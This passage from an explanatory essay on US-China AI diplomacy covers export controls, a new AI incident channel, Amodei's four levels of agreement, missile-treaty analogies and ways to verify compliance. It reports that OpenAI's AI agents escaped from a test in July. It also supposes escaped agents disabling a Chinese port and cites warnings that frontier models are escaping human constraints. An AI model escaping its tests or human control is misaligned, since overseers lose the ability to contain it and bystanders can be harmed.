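| Paris Call, 2026 | Safety and security | 6 countries, including France and Canada, and 10 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | US, China, Google and Meta |

The United States and China have both signed only two AI summit declarations, those from Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and neither obliged them to do anything burdensome. Climate negotiators similarly accepted weaker obligations in return for wider participation when they replaced the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets with the pledges of the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined.

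### Rivalry and shared danger

The American government is publicly committed to winning an AI race, according to NIPP (2026), a defense think tank. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology but acknowledged that its harmful elements need careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, supports talks with China but has written that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

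The United States also tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting chip exports. China can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a license, but nothing more advanced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that attackers are already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had also been renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. On the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, a rule took effect requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access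 to chips abroad entirely.

Export controls are therefore a way for one country to slow another's AI development. If they lengthen the American lead, American companies have more time to be careful. But they also give Chinese leaders a reason to build chips that Washington can't withhold, and to suspect that American proposals for a slowdown are meant to keep China behind. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is developing its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes both the controls and the belief behind them that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

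Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A safety agreement is compatible with export controls if China is worried enough about losing control of AI to accept limits without getting chips in return. Otherwise, refusing to relax the controls rules out what may be the most valuable thing the United States could offer.

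China presents itself as the supporter of common rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. In 2025 his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which NIPP sees as a challenge to the British and American testing institutes. China would also benefit from such a body because a country that is behind gains from shared technology and from rules that bind the country ahead.

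Some signs suggest that China's concern about control is more than diplomacy. On November 3, China's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay includes a warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

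An essay does not set policy, and Chinese companies continue to release powerful open-weight models. But the common American argument that China would never slow down is weaker if Chinese leaders fear the same disaster.

### The hotline and the "minimum guardrails"

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They haven't said publicly what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of results uses "AI" throughout (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*).

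Even a simple hotline could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and disabled a Chinese port, Chinese officials would have only hours to decide whether the United States had attacked them. A call from Washington could explain what had happened and perhaps help them stop the agents. But a hotline wouldn't make such an escape less likely, and it would work only if the Chinese officials believed the caller.

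In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement Bessent described goes further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies.

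### Four levels of agreement

Amodei's September essay describes four possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries, from most to least feasible. The Associated Press lists them, and the other two columns of this table show why each agreement is harder than the one above it.

| Agreement | What a country gives up | What other countries need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Very little that it wants | Whether its models help with those uses |
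| Test models for cyber, biological and similar risks before release, possibly through a global standards body | Some time and some secrecy | How its models perform in the tests |
| Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself | Part of its fastest route to an advantage | What its companies do before they have a product |
| Pace all AI development, or pause it | Much of the advantage and income it hoped for | All of its large-scale AI development |

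The more a country stands to lose by keeping an agreement alone, the more it needs to trust the others. In the assurance game between Alder and Birch, Alder needed only a one-in-three chance that Birch would be careful, because caution would gain Alder 2 if Birch was careful and lose it 1 if Birch was not. If Alder stood to lose 8 instead of 1, the chance would have to be above 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A government loses almost nothing by keeping a ban on helping terrorists make a virus, even if others ignore it, but a government that paused alone could lose a technology that it expects to decide the balance of power.

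A lack of trust isn't the only obstacle to a global body that tests models. Such a body would need rules about who runs it, and Kratsios has rejected anything like "a globalist scheme of control". He would presumably object even if the inspectors were perfectly reliable.

A speed limit also affects the leader and the follower differently. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Suppose American models are 12 points ahead on some scale of capability, and both countries gain 2 points a month. China will reach today's American level in six months. If both slow to 1 point a month, the gap remains 12 points, but China needs a year to reach that level. China might still agree if it thought the extra safety was worth the delay, or if it got something else in return.

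### What missile treaties could count

Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Those treaties limited how much the superpowers could destroy but left each able to deter the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. Each could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. Later treaties let inspectors visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles.

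Launchers were easy to count but an imperfect measure of danger. After 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limits. Counting AI chips has the same weakness. If two countries each agreed to have no more than a million chips, and better methods doubled what a chip could do every year, then after three years each country's chips could do what eight million could have done at the start.

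Missile limits were also easier to accept because a country that could already destroy its enemy gained little from another hundred missiles. Many people in both governments expect better AI to keep bringing more power, so accepting a cap on AI would mean giving up more. If skeptics are right that a lead in AI won't bring domination, the comparison with missiles is closer.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles once their forces were roughly equal. China, with a much smaller arsenal, has long refused to join such agreements. According to Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, the last US-Russian treaty, New START, expired in February 2026 and left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s. They cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. A country that rejects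 nuclear limits while its arsenal is behind may also reject limits on AI while it is behind in AI.

In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests a way around this problem for nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China would each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, so none would have to make cuts, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. Lewis concedes that the pledge wouldn't limit warheads or stop China from moving toward parity, but thinks it would give the three countries time to talk.

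Governments could try the same approach with AI by banning something that no company is known to have done, such as letting a model build its successor without human involvement, so nobody would have to give up an existing advantage. However, satellites can't detect this kind of research as they can missiles.

### What inspectors could see

A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and very few factories can make them, so sales and production records can show roughly how much computing power a country has obtained. They don't show how that power is used, and outside governments will know less about China's chips as China makes more of its own.

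Large data centers are visible to satellites and need as much electricity as a city. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the biggest one in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, enough for about 470,000 chips if each chip and its supporting equipment used 2 kilowatts. But a power meter can't reliably show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limit on building data centers would therefore be easier to check than a limit on self-improvement, though it would also cost the industry far more.

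Inspectors inside a company can find out what its chips are used for by reading training records, interviewing staff and testing models. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that outsiders can do this now when a company agrees. Letting in inspectors from a rival country is much harder, because the records that show how fast an AI company is progressing may also show the rival how to progress as quickly. Counting the warheads on a missile, by contrast, doesn't teach an inspector how to build one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Anthropic has redacted similar information even from METR's public reports.

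Incident reports can warn other governments about a failure that might spread, and many reports together can show which precautions don't work. They reveal little about whether a country is keeping to a speed limit, because a company can break the limit without having an accident. They also cover only what somebody has noticed and agreed to report.

Researchers are trying to solve the secrecy problem with devices that would confirm a few facts about what a chip is doing without exposing the model. In a 2025 study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify international agreements on AI, including security features inside chips, separate monitors attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually combine such methods to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to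 be built or thoroughly tested.

Governments can count large data centers today and could send inspectors as soon as they agreed to. They can't yet rely on a device to confirm what a rival's chips are doing without revealing the rival's secrets. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. This would require little sacrifice compared with a slowdown, and it would give later negotiators more ways to verify an agreement.

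### Waiting for a crisis or starting small

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on global rules only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore. They think the obstacles are too basic for better summits to remove. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to restrain them by treaty when it can regulate at home. China guards its models, and countries without frontier companies care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. Regulators are also far weaker than the industry. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major laboratories spend in a week.

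A crisis can change this by making delay look more dangerous than agreement. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to notify one another of accidents. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues find that such responses work best when institutions and experts are already in place. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable and give their AI institutes formal powers to act in an emergency.

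Their examples show that a crisis can produce cooperation, but not how often it does. They acknowledge that the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. In the United States, the killing of 20 children at Sandy Hook led to no new federal gun law. More importantly, people concerned about loss of control fear a first disaster that leaves nobody able to respond. If that fear is justified, counting on a crisis to bring about cooperation would be reckless, even with a treaty ready.

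Others think narrow agreements can come first. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Neither country wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, whichever is ahead in AI, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements about AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

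Events since March partly support this view. The United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident channel without a catastrophe prompting them, although the escape of OpenAI's agents two months earlier may have helped. They also extended their understanding about human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations. But these steps required both countries to give up little. Keeping such promises doesn't show that a country would keep one that required a larger sacrifice, so a series of narrow agreements may never lead to a speed limit.

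The two views are closer than they sound, because Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible and recommend diplomatic back channels before a crisis. A hotline that officials have already used for small incidents would be more useful in a large one. Limited time is a problem for both views. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a deal on advanced AI will look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis than like the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate. The two leaders settled the missile crisis within two weeks, but they were bargaining over missiles that American aircraft could photograph.

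### Two deadlines in 2027

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The G20 includes both China and the United States, but it works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. The main test will be whether members accept independent checks, because Britain could probably get every signature for a statement about human control and beneficial use, as India did for its declaration in New Delhi.

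A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue the effort. Most of the UN's members could adopt a framework without the United States or China, but they could not make either country admit inspectors.
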